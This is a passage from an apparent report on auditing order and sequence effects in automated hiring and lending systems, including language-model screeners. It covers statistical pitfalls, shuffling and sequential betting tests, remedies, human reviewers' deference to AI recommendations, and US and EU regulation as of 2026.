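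Changes in the cut-off can create a false pattern even if the order is random. For example, the lender's rising cut-off lowers selection rates from 70% to 55% for group A and from 60% to 30% for group B. Suppose the groups are the same size, half the decisions fall under each cut-off, and no decision affects another. An acceptance is more likely to come from the period with the lower cut-off, so the next decision probably does too.

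| Previous decision | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 64.1% | 48.1% | 15.9 points |
| Rejected | 60.7% | 41.4% | 19.3 points |

The gap seems to narrow by 3.4 points after an acceptance. This false consistency pattern would disappear if the auditor compared only decisions made under the same cut-off. But if acceptances use up the budget and so raise the cut-off, the same adjustment would remove a real sequence effect. She should therefore report the result with and without the adjustment.

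Model updates cause the same problem when the old and new versions have different selection rates and gaps. The auditor should estimate the effect separately for each version and set aside the first decisions after an update, because their history came from the old model.

If the log doesn't record group membership, the auditor may have to infer it from names or addresses, and errors in this proxy usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the proxy puts a random 15% of each in the wrong one. A 10-point change in the gap will then look like 7 points. If she also uses the proxy to distinguish accepted group B applicants from accepted group A applicants in the history, it will look like about 5. More data won't correct this. If the errors aren't random, for example because the proxy works worse for well-qualified applicants, the effect could look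 either larger or smaller than it is.

The auditor also has to decide how far back a history goes and what to count in it. She could look at the last decision or the last ten, and count any acceptance, only acceptances from group B, or only unbroken runs of acceptances. Trying five lengths with four ways of counting would take 20 tests. If these were independent and the system had no sequence effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 64%. The last decision is a sensible choice for the main test, since recent cases had the most influence on judges and interviewers. She can search for other patterns in half the sessions, then test whatever she finds on the other half.

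### The short-sequence trap

Working out how often an acceptance follows an acceptance in each session of a log, and then averaging the sessions, gives a result that is too low. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) show why in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, using three tosses of a fair coin. The table gives, for each of the eight equally likely sequences, the share of heads among tosses that come straight after a head.

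| Sequence | Tosses straight after a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Six sequences have a share, and the average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + ½ + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%. But the tosses are independent, and 4 of the 8 tosses in the second column are heads, exactly half. The average is too low because it gives every sequence the same weight. HHH has two tosses in the second column, both heads, but counts no more than HTT, which has only one, a tail.

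The error is larger if the auditor compares decisions after an acceptance with decisions after a rejection. Miller and Sanjurjo prove that if decisions are independent and have the same chance of acceptance, the difference in acceptance rates within a sequence of *n* decisions averages −1/(*n* − 1), whatever that chance is. In sessions of six, the acceptance rate would average 20 points lower after an acceptance than after a rejection, even if earlier decisions had no effect. In sessions of 100, it would average about 1 point lower. The error grows if the auditor looks at decisions that follow longer runs. In 100 fair coin tosses, the share of heads after five heads in a row averages about 35%, rather than 50%.

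This can produce a false licensing pattern. Suppose each session has three applicants, each equally likely to come from either group, and the system accepts each applicant with 50% probability. The auditor looks at applicants who directly follow an accepted group B applicant, calculates each group's selection rate within each session, and averages those rates across sessions. She will get 50% for group A but only 46% for group B. Accepting a group B applicant can add the next applicant to the same group's sample, which makes the first acceptance count for less in that session's rate, while accepting a group A applicant never does this. If every applicant came from group B, the average would be 42%, as for the coin.

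The same error misled researchers for decades. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky had 26 college basketball players take up to 100 shots each to test whether players have a "hot hand". On average, the players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses in a row. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the hot hand became a standard example of an illusion. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures for the bias, the average advantage after a run of hits rose from 3 to 13 percentage points and became significant.

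Regressions on short sequences have a closely related bias when they include fixed effects, which analysts often use to give each session or decision-maker a separate average. Chen and colleagues therefore avoided fixed effects in their main results for judges and loan officers. For loan officers, they instead controlled for each officer's approval rate in other sessions.

Pooling all the decisions, so that each one counts equally, removes the bias if every session has the same acceptance rate. If the rates differ, pooling creates the opposite error. Suppose half the sessions accept 80% of applicants and half accept 20%, with no sequence effect in either. In the pooled data, 68% of applicants who follow an acceptance are accepted, compared with 32% of those who follow a rejection, because most acceptances come from the sessions with the 80% rate.

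### Shuffling the decisions

A shuffling test avoids both errors. The auditor randomly reorders the applicants within each session, keeping each applicant's group, qualifications and decision together. She then recalculates the change in the gap exactly as she did for the real order, and repeats the shuffle and calculation several thousand times. She compares the real result with the shuffled results instead of with zero, because the shuffled sessions have the same lengths and acceptance rates as the real ones, and so the calculation has the same bias in them.

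In a session of six decisions with four acceptances, three of the five decisions other than any given acceptance are also acceptances. In the shuffled orders, an average of 60% of applicants who follow an acceptance are therefore accepted. The rate is 80% for applicants who follow a rejection, because four of the other five decisions are acceptances. A real log with these two rates would not be evidence of a sequence effect, despite the 20-point difference.

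Suppose the gap between groups widens by 9 points after an accepted group B applicant in the real order. In the shuffled orders, it widens by 4 points on average, with 95% of results between −2 and 10. The best estimate of the effect is then 5 points instead of 9, and chance could explain it. If only 1% of shuffles had reached 9 points, the auditor would have good evidence that the order mattered.

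Shuffling is valid only if, in a system with no sequence effect, every order of the decisions within a session would be equally likely. This assumption fails if the chance of acceptance changes during the session for some other reason. If a lender raises its cut-off at noon, for example, the real acceptances are concentrated in the morning while the shuffled ones are spread across the day, so the test produces a false positive. The same happens if the strongest applicants come first, the model changes partway through, or an employer hires until its vacancies are full and then rejects everyone else.

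Linked applications can also distort the results. Judges nearly always give the same decision to members of a family seeking asylum together, so Chen and colleagues counted each family as one case. An auditor of loans should likewise count joint applicants as one case.

The auditor can often fix the test by shuffling only within blocks that share a cut-off, model version and hour of the day. Smaller blocks make the test's assumption more plausible but leave fewer possible orders, which makes an effect harder to detect. Shuffling removes every effect of order, including a general change in strictness, so a significant result shows that order matters but not that it matters differently for each group. To show a difference between groups, the auditor also needs the interaction from the regression and its margin of error.

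### Checking the records as they arrive

An auditor may want to check a growing log every month, but ordinary tests don't account for repeated checks. If she runs a test at the 5% level ten times as the data accumulate in equal steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If she keeps checking indefinitely, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this by turning the audit into a game. An imaginary sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. Each round uses one decision from each group, and multiplies her wealth by

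1 + λ(*Y*ᴬ − *Y*ᴮ)

Here *Y* is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and λ is the size of her bet, which she has to choose before seeing the decisions. With a λ of 0.2, her wealth grows by 20% if the system accepts only the group A applicant, shrinks by 20% if it accepts only the group B applicant, and stays the same if both get the same decision.

If the groups have equal selection rates, no betting strategy can make the auditor's wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, she concludes that the system is unfair only once her wealth reaches 20. This limit holds for the whole audit, however often she checks the results and whenever she stops.

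Suppose the system accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the decisions in each pair are independent. With λ fixed at 0.2, the sceptic's wealth would typically reach 20 after about 100 pairs. Chugg and colleagues instead adjust λ after every round based on the results so far, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the size or direction of the gap. They also extend the method to allow for gaps below a chosen tolerance and for populations or models that change over time. They tested it on credit-default, census and insurance data.

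Their audit tests for a gap between groups, so it would miss a sequence effect that cancels out in the totals. An auditor could adapt it by using four decisions per round, one from each group directly after an accepted group B applicant and one from each group elsewhere. The sceptic would then bet on the difference between the two gaps:

1 + λ[(*Y*ᴬ₁ − *Y*ᴮ₁) − (*Y*ᴬ₀ − *Y*ᴮ₀)]

The 1 marks decisions after the accepted group B applicant, and the 0 marks the others. The difference can be as large as 2 in either direction, so λ must stay between −0.5 and 0.5 to keep her wealth from going below zero. If history doesn't change the gap, her wealth again doesn't tend to grow. The bets protect against repeated checking but not against the other problems with records. For example, if the cut-off changes between the decisions in a round, her wealth may grow without any sequence effect.

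*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) presents monitors for decision-makers that behave like a Markov chain, a process in which the current state determines the chances of each possible next state. One type of monitor gives a range that is very likely to contain the system's true unfairness at any single moment. Another gives ranges that are very likely to all be correct throughout the run, which an auditor needs if she may act on any of them. The paper tests its monitors on simulated bank lending and college admissions.

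*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which the auditor can query a system but wants to use as few queries as possible. She submits cases one at a time from a fixed pool and stops when the evidence shows whether the system stays within a set tolerance. The method can also use outputs more detailed than yes or no, but the paper treats those results as a proxy for a test of the decisions themselves. Because the cases come from a pool rather than the live queue, the audit would detect a sequence effect only if the auditor built the histories into her queries.

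## Removing sequence effects from systems and from human reviewers

A sequence effect can occur only if something carries over from one decision to the next, so the surest remedy is to prevent the carryover. Software operators can often do this by starting every case from the same state. Operators who want to process cases together have less effective options.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
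|---|---|---|
| A fresh context for each case | Reactions to earlier cases in the conversation | Memory files, counters, bias in isolated decisions |
| Scoring each file alone, then comparing scores | Effects of order in lists and pairs | Sensitivity to wording and layout, bias in isolated decisions |
| Random order | Any group's systematic advantage from its place in the list | Reactions to the previous case |
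| Averaging over several orders | Most of the effect of position | Effects of who else is in the batch |
| Mixing expected acceptances and rejections | Drift during the conversation, in one experiment | A shift in the answers as a whole |
| Statistical correction | The average shift, if the operator measures it well | Errors for cases or groups that shift differently |

### A fresh context for each case

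An operator gives a language model a fresh context by sending each application in a separate request, with the same instructions and no earlier cases. Temkit recommends this wherever one changed verdict could do real harm, and gives hiring as an example. The argument is mostly logical, since a model's output can't depend on text the model doesn't receive.

Starting a fresh context for each applicant doesn't clear an agent's memory or reset a budget. An employer would also have to switch the memory off, or use the same frozen copy of it for every applicant until the vacancy closes. A lender could set one cut-off for the whole month instead of raising it as the money runs out.

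Removing the sequence effect also leaves any bias in isolated decisions in place, and may expose it. In the 1,000-applicant example, judging each applicant in a fresh context could raise group B's selection rate from 50% to 55%, its rate when the previous applicant was not a selected member of group B. The impact ratio would then fall from 1.0 to 0.91, with group A now selected at the lower rate. The sequence effect had been hiding a preference for group B, which the operator would have to address separately.

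Smaller changes are less reliable. Kapetanovic and colleagues told a model to ignore earlier information, which worked on one of their tasks and failed on another. In Temkit's experiments, the standardised effect was half as large for GPT-5.2 as for the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano, but it did not disappear. Temkit also tried three temperature settings on one model and found no significant difference.

Temkit suggests that operators who can't use a fresh context for every case use one only when the model is uncertain. Decisions in uncertain cases shifted most on average, but items that a model had answered the same way every time made up 88% of the cells that Temkit sorted by certainty and accounted for about 72% of the net shift. Uncertain cases are also hard to identify, because a model's apparent certainty within a conversation may already reflect the earlier cases. Running a case alone to check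 requires the fresh context that the compromise was meant to avoid.

### Scoring files alone and comparing them later

An employer with three interviews to offer has to compare applicants at some point, but a model can score each file alone and ordinary software can then rank the scores. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, used this method on 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. No model received two résumés together, so the order of a pair could not affect the result. They did not also test joint scoring, so the experiment can't show how much scoring résumés separately helps.

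Even when a system scores each résumé independently, wording and layout can affect the result. Chen and Xiao wrote each résumé in up to five forms with the same facts, including a wordier version and one with the layout errors that document software can introduce. Language models scored the résumés, and changing the form changed which of two candidates came out ahead, or whether they tied, in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs, but its result still changed in 29.6% of comparisons. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, and all the models were small. Still, an applicant whose résumé picks up layout errors in conversion could lose a place even if other applicants' files have no effect on her score.

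Scoring alone also removes the decoy effect that Valkanova and Yordanov found, unless the ranking software then rescales the scores within each batch.

### Keeping cases together

Random order is easy to implement and stops one group from always getting the worst positions in a list, but the system can still react to the previous case. The 1,000 applicants were already in random order, and 16 of them still lost a place because of who came before them.

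Averaging over several orders goes further. If a system picks one of four equally qualified applicants, rotating the list over four runs gives each of them an average chance of 25%, however strongly the system favours one position. The operator pays for four runs instead of one. Averaging doesn't remove the influence of the other applicants, because they are the same in every run. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over every possible order, and their decoys still changed the results.

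When Temkit mixed good and bad items, the models' answers did not drift significantly. But on average they were further from the models' isolated answers (a standardised shift of 0.46) than when the items were sorted from good to bad (0.07). The second figure may be low because early and late shifts in opposite directions cancelled out.

Mixing is also awkward in hiring because the operator has to know roughly who will succeed before the system has judged anyone. If only 10 of 100 applicants are strong, a batch with equal numbers of expected acceptances and rejections can hold at most 20 people.

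A statistical correction is meant to undo the shift afterwards. If a model accepts borderline files 50% of the time alone and 40% of the time after five rejections, the operator could add 10 percentage points to its stated probability of acceptance after such a run. Temkit proposed correcting the model's probabilities or using B-score to flag suspect answers, but tested neither. Applying the same correction to every case would be wrong for many of them, because Temkit's average bias score was +0.055 for items whose merits matched the history's usual verdict and −0.116 for items whose merits did not. If the effect also differs by group, the correction would have to as well, and adjusting scores by group may itself be unlawful.

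Temkit also advises operators to watch the running share of acceptances. This could catch a system that becomes steadily stricter, but it would miss the one in the 1,000-applicant example, which accepts about half of applicants throughout.

### What separate requests cost

According to Temkit, fresh contexts cost more because the operator loses prompt caching, a discount for text that the supplier's servers have recently processed. Whether fresh contexts actually cost more depends on the number of cases and on what the supplier discounts.

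Suppose an employer screens 30 applicants. The instructions are 1,000 tokens, each CV is 1,000 tokens and each answer is 100. The supplier charges $2 per million input tokens and takes 90% off cached text, with no charge for storing it. Generating the answers costs the same either way, so the comparison counts them only where the model has to read them again as input.

Because a shared conversation includes all the earlier CVs and answers each time, its total input for *n* applicants is

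2,000*n* + 1,100 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

For 30 applicants that is 60,000 + 478,500 = 538,500 tokens. Separate requests need only the first part, 60,000.

| Method | Input, in full-price tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared conversation, no discount | 538,500 | $1.08 |
| Shared conversation, cached text discounted | 84,360 | $0.17 |
| Separate requests, no discount | 60,000 | $0.12 |
| Separate requests, repeated instructions discounted | 33,900 | $0.07 |
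| All 30 CVs in one prompt | 31,000 | $0.06 |

Separate requests cost less than the conversation here, even if only the conversation gets the discount. In that case, the conversation would be cheaper for 2 to 14 applicants, but its cost rises roughly with the square of their number. One prompt with all the CVs is the cheapest option, although running it in ten different orders would cost $0.62. Longer files or models that write out their reasoning would raise every figure, but at these prices the cost of fresh contexts is a poor reason to accept a sequence effect in hiring.

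### Retesting after a change

The auditor should first confirm that the operator has applied the remedy. If the remedy is to give each case a fresh context, she can check that the logged requests contain nothing from earlier cases. She should then repeat the controlled sequence test, because a counter or memory outside the prompt may still connect the decisions. She also needs to run an isolated test, because the remedy may have exposed or created a gap.

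She should run the old and new versions side by side on the same files, in case the model has changed since the last test. She also needs some histories the developer has never seen, since the developer may have tuned the system to the published ones. She should not retest only the histories that looked worst, because they probably looked bad partly by chance and would tend to improve even if nothing had changed.

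A result that is no longer significant doesn't prove that the remedy worked. Suppose a fair history widened the gap by 7 points before the change and by 3 points after it, with 12,560 independent decisions in each test. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The second result is not significant, but its 90% interval runs from about 0 to 6 points, which extends beyond a 5-point margin, so the auditor can't yet conclude that the effect is small. The improvement of 4 points has a 95% interval from about −1 to 9, so the auditor can't yet conclude that the effect has shrunk either.

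Changes such as a new model version, new instructions, a new memory feature or a new rule for setting the cut-off should trigger another test. Facchini found that a model's preferences had changed while its name stayed the same, which is a reason to also repeat the test on a fixed schedule.

### When a person has the last word

Many employers rely on human review to catch the software's mistakes. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites survey data in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicant without human review. Review helps only if the reviewer overrides bad recommendations. If the recommendations have a 20-point gap after a certain history, and a reviewer adopts 90% of them and decides the rest without any gap, the final decisions still have an 18-point gap.

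Reviewers can also add effects, and nobody can clear their memory between cases. A reviewer may accept a strong female candidate and then feel freer to reject the next woman, which would be moral licensing. A reviewer who has heard that the system passed a bias audit may stop looking for unfair recommendations. Another may defer to the system regardless of earlier cases or audit results. All three might approve the same unfair rejection, but these problems need different remedies.

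The most direct evidence is for deference to AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI recommendations. HCAMag reports that people chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI moderately favoured either group, so did they. When the bias was severe, they chose the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time. Wilson and colleagues found that a biased system could sway even people who considered its recommendations poor or unimportant.

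An implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links groups with particular ideas, showed promise as a remedy. Participants who took one first were 13% more likely to select candidates who went against common stereotypes about race and status. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests including such tests in training for hiring staff. A test taken just before one session may not have the same effect months later.

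*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measures how fairly men and women appeared among the candidates at each stage on a real recruitment platform, with higher scores being fairer. The software's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the candidates that recruiters chose from them scored 0.791, so recruiters did not simply copy the software. Manual searches without recommendations scored 0.813. Manual searches made after recruiters had looked at the recommendations scored highest, so seeing the recommendations first seems to have made the later search fairer. But if recruiters decided for themselves when to skip the recommendations, differences between recruiters or jobs could explain part of this result.

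These recruiters worked with ordinary recommendations, whereas Wilson and colleagues built the bias into the recommendations they used. An employer therefore can't assume that reviewers will correct a system's recommendations or that they will copy them.

### Licensing, scrutiny and pay

The experiments on moral credentials tested people who had made a fair choice themselves, but not people reviewing an AI's recommendations. The largest replication that used a hiring choice found almost no effect for race and a reversed effect for gender. The evidence for licensing is strongest for people who know that someone is watching them, as a reviewer does when a manager reads every override.

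Closer supervision is still the usual advice. *Mixed signals* (Dover, Kaiser and Major, 2019) recommends building accountability into diversity initiatives. ACM-W Europe's *The Moral Credential Effect* suggests bias audits with feedback, criteria set before anyone sees the names, and a colleague's review of each decision. People who expect to have to justify a decision may well show less bias in general, even if being watched makes licensing more likely. Nobody has measured which effect is larger among people reviewing AI recommendations.

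Changing how reviewers are paid may be safer. The Indian loan officers who earned money for every approval tended to decide each application the opposite way from the one before, and this nearly stopped when their pay depended on accuracy. The experiment did not measure a gap between groups, but an employer could still avoid paying reviewers by the number of people they approve or reject.

### Reassurance from a fair-looking organisation

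A passed audit is a credential for the system or the employer, not for the reviewer. The closest evidence concerns statements, training and awards that make an organisation look fair. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reported six experiments on whether such signals make people less likely to notice discrimination.

In one experiment, 66 White men saw a list of 20 men and 20 women with matching qualifications, then an interview shortlist of seven men and three women, which gave the women an impact ratio of 0.43. Half the participants had read that managers took a course called "Fostering Women's Success", and the other half had read about "Fostering Employee Success". Those who read about the women's course rated their willingness to side with women who sued at 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.23 for the others. Both groups remembered the number of women on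 the shortlist about equally well, so the course title affected how they judged the facts more than whether they noticed them.

Other signals had similar effects.

| Signal | Participants | What they judged | With the signal | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity statement and training | 39 White male students | Whether a company that paid women 81% of men's salaries discriminated (1–10) | 6.85 | 8.53 |
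| Award from *Working Mother* magazine | 55 White men, after exclusions | Whether a real sex discrimination claim was valid (1–7) | 4.22 | 4.87 |
| Diversity statement | 150 White adults | Whether a Black employee's claim was valid (1–7) | 4.35 | 4.79 |

In the last of these experiments, participants also liked the employee less if they had read the diversity statement.

Most of the samples were small, and some results were fragile. In the largest experiment, with about 240 White adults, a diversity statement raised the company's average fairness rating from 4.33 to 4.63. The difference was not significant within the group that had seen that the company promoted 28% of White employees and 10% of minority employees. Participants in these experiments judged a company's past conduct rather than choosing anyone for a job.

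*Insidious procedures* comes closer to what a reviewer does. Participants thought an unfair personnel procedure was fairer to minorities if the company had won a diversity award instead of an unrelated one. The diversity award also made White participants more willing to use the procedure. A bias audit could reassure a reviewer in the same way, although a reviewer might trust a technical test more or less than an award.

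*It's fair for us* (Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, 2015) extended the research to women, who also judged a company as less discriminatory if it had won recognition for gender diversity. The 2013 and 2015 teams shared members, and the 2015 experiments were new ones rather than replications. No independent team appears to have directly replicated the 2013 results.

Reviewers may also misunderstand what the audit covered. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that people overseeing a hiring system under the EU's AI Act need not adopt the supplier's statistical measure of fairness, but should consider what EU discrimination law requires. A reviewer who hears only that the system "passed" might wrongly think the legal question is settled.

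### Merit language and bonuses

An employer may also reassure its staff by telling them it rewards only merit. Castilla and Benard (2010), in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, tested this with 445 people, mostly business students with work experience. Each divided $1,000 in bonuses among three employees of an invented company. A man and a woman had equally good reviews, and the third employee had a weaker one. Some participants first read and ticked company values about fairness and pay for performance. The others ticked values that did not emphasise merit.

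| Study | Participants | Man's lead with merit values | Man's lead with other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | $46 | −$52 |
| Second, with a woman as the weaker employee | 115 | $34 | −$47 |
| Third, with more neutral comparison values | 101 | $46 | −$2 |

The comparison values in the first two studies stressed managers' discretion. Castilla and Benard suspected that participants had taken this as a sign of bias against women and tried to compensate. When the researchers removed that language, the woman's advantage disappeared.

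The third study is therefore the fairest test, but its evidence is weak. Merit values shifted the gap by about $48, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.161), even though the man's lead with merit values was significant on its own. The first two studies found clear changes, but part of each came from the advantage the discretion language gave women.

Participants also rated whether hiring each employee had been the right decision. The effect on those ratings was smaller and not significant in the first two studies, so the results for bonuses may not extend to hiring.

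Castilla and Benard offer moral credentials as one explanation, since ticking a statement about fairness resembles rejecting a sexist one. Another is that people who feel objective trust their own stereotypes more. The studies tested neither explanation. There appears to be no direct replication. *Meritocracy at Work?* (Mun and colleagues, 2021) links merit-based rewards to the gender pay gap, but it examines pay practices rather than repeating the experiment.

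### Testing the reviewers

An employer or auditor can test for all three kinds of reviewer in one experiment with practice files. Each reviewer decides on a series of applicants, some of them borderline. Half the reviewers see a borderline file with a group A name and half see the same file with a group B name, so that nobody meets both copies. The experiment randomises three more things:

1. Case order. The borderline file comes either just before or just after an outstanding group B applicant, whom almost anyone would accept.
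2. The audit message. Reviewers read that the system has passed either an independent bias audit or an independent data-security audit.
3. The recommendation. The system recommends accepting the borderline applicant, recommends rejecting her or gives no recommendation, with equal chances for both groups.

| Reviewer | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Licensed by an earlier choice | The gap widens after the reviewer accepts the outstanding group B applicant |
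| Reassured by the audit | The reviewer overturns fewer rejections of group B after reading about the bias audit |
| Deferring to the system | The reviewer follows recommendations for both groups, whatever the order or message |

If the bias-audit message makes reviewers follow more recommendations for both groups equally, it has increased deference in general. The first result could also come from contrast with the outstanding applicant. The auditor can check this by showing some reviewers the outstanding file marked as already accepted by a colleague. These reviewers see the same contrast but haven't made a fair choice themselves, so any moral licensing effect should disappear.

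Detecting a 10-percentage-point change in the gap takes about 3,140 decisions on borderline files if selection rates are near 50%. If each reviewer decides ten such files, the test needs 314 reviewers, or about 455 if decisions by the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.05. The same decisions can test both case order and the audit message, because each splits the whole sample in half. Testing whether a passed audit makes licensing stronger would take four times as many decisions. Few employers have that many reviewers, so a supplier would probably have to run the test across its customers.

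Practice files protect real applicants, but reviewers may behave more carefully if they know the files aren't real. The messages reviewers receive should also be true. If the system has passed both audits, the auditor can randomise which result each reviewer hears first and tell them the other result afterwards.

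## Whether audits should be required to test sequences

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on automated hiring and lending in the United States or the European Union requires a sequence test. None mentions such tests, so none expressly bans them. Some of the laws concern totals, some individual decisions and some a system's behaviour over time, so they differ in how likely they are to expose a sequence effect by accident.

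### New York City

*NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the requirements of the city's bias audit law, Local Law 144. If a tool selects candidates, the yearly audit must "at a minimum" give each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The auditor must use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real decisions, unless there are too few records for a statistically significant result.

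An auditor can meet these requirements with a spreadsheet that doesn't record the order of the decisions, so the audit would not reveal a sequence effect. But the words "at a minimum" allow further testing. If the historical data include time stamps, the auditor could run a sequence test on the same records at little extra cost. An employer could also add a controlled sequence test, but an employer that already has enough records could not substitute it for the required audit.

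The rule is poorly suited to systems with memory. An employer that has never used a tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data, but if the tool builds a separate memory for each recruiter, the audited results depend on memories the new employer won't have. The rule also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An agent that makes suggestions to a recruiter, who weighs them against other factors, could fall outside the law.

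Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller covering July 2023 to June 2025. The city had checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department responsible.

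Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an early survey in which students visited the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in the city and found 14 audit reports. Some of the other employers probably used no tool that the law covers, so the survey does not show how many broke it.

The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. That may change under a new commissioner with a larger budget and a new data analysis division. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list the automated hiring tools they use.

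The audits may also need new group definitions, because the city takes its categories from the EEO-1, a federal workforce report. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting that data (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

### Federal law on hiring and lending

Federal law prohibits discrimination in hiring and lending but doesn't require bias audits, so a test matters mainly as evidence. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of their group. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without a good enough reason.

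An employer can be liable under employment law even if its overall results are balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that Black candidates failed more often than White candidates, then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that the final result did not excuse the test, because the law protects individuals as well as groups. The case concerned one stage of a selection process, and no court appears to have applied it to the order of decisions, but its reasoning would help an applicant who lost a place through a sequence effect that cancelled out over the year.

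The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that this liability covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. In *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Knappenberger (2026) reports that the office would also require a claimant to show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity and that another practice would serve the employer equally well. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts.

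A controlled sequence test could meet both demands better than a comparison of totals. It isolates one cause, and the alternative practice is often obvious, such as judging each applicant in a fresh context. If changing only the name on a file changes the decision, the result is also evidence of disparate treatment, though a court may still ask whether anyone intended it.

Lending rules have changed more. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised an "effects test" for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test, effective July 21, 2026. National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes this as a break with decades of practice by Congress, courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement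 Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. The bureau will no longer use statistical analysis of disparate impact under the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

Lenders must still tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Each notice covers only one decision, so these notices are unlikely to expose a sequence effect. A lender that raises its cut-off as its budget runs down can truthfully tell an applicant that her score was too low, without mentioning that the same score would have been enough a week earlier.

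Banks also have to follow guidance on managing the risks of their models. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, reports that the current US guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. If so, it leaves out the systems most likely to carry memory from one applicant to the next.

### Colorado and California

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before the main duties took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers hiring and lending decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law drops the earlier requirement for impact assessments. The law also does not require bias audits.

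The law provides remedies for individual decisions. A rejected applicant must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human review, which the employer or lender must provide if commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply default to the system's output. A good reviewer might therefore reverse a rejection caused by a sequence effect without learning that the effect existed.

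Developers must also tell their customers about a system's "known limitations". A developer would probably have to disclose a sequence effect that it found through testing, but has nothing to disclose if it never tested for one. Employers and lenders must keep records for three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied with the law, and the listed examples do not include the order of decisions.

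California's employment rules, which took effect on October 1, 2025, make evidence about anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence against one, according to Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025). An employer may skip testing, but the lack of a test can then count against it in court. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the rules when they write, in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, that testing is required. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* gives a closer description.

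The rules also make the quality, scope and recency of a test relevant, so sequence tests could have a role without any new law. If an employer tested résumés one at a time but judged real applicants thirty in a single conversation, a claimant could argue that the test did not cover the system in use. Employers must also keep their automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). Those records might support a later sequence test if they show the order in which applicants were judged.

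### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems take effect on December 2, 2027, after a delay agreed in 2026.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to covering sequence effects. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs to later operations, which the Act calls feedback loops. Retraining a model on its own decisions clearly fits this description. It is unclear whether a language model "continues to learn" if its weights stay fixed while its memory file grows.

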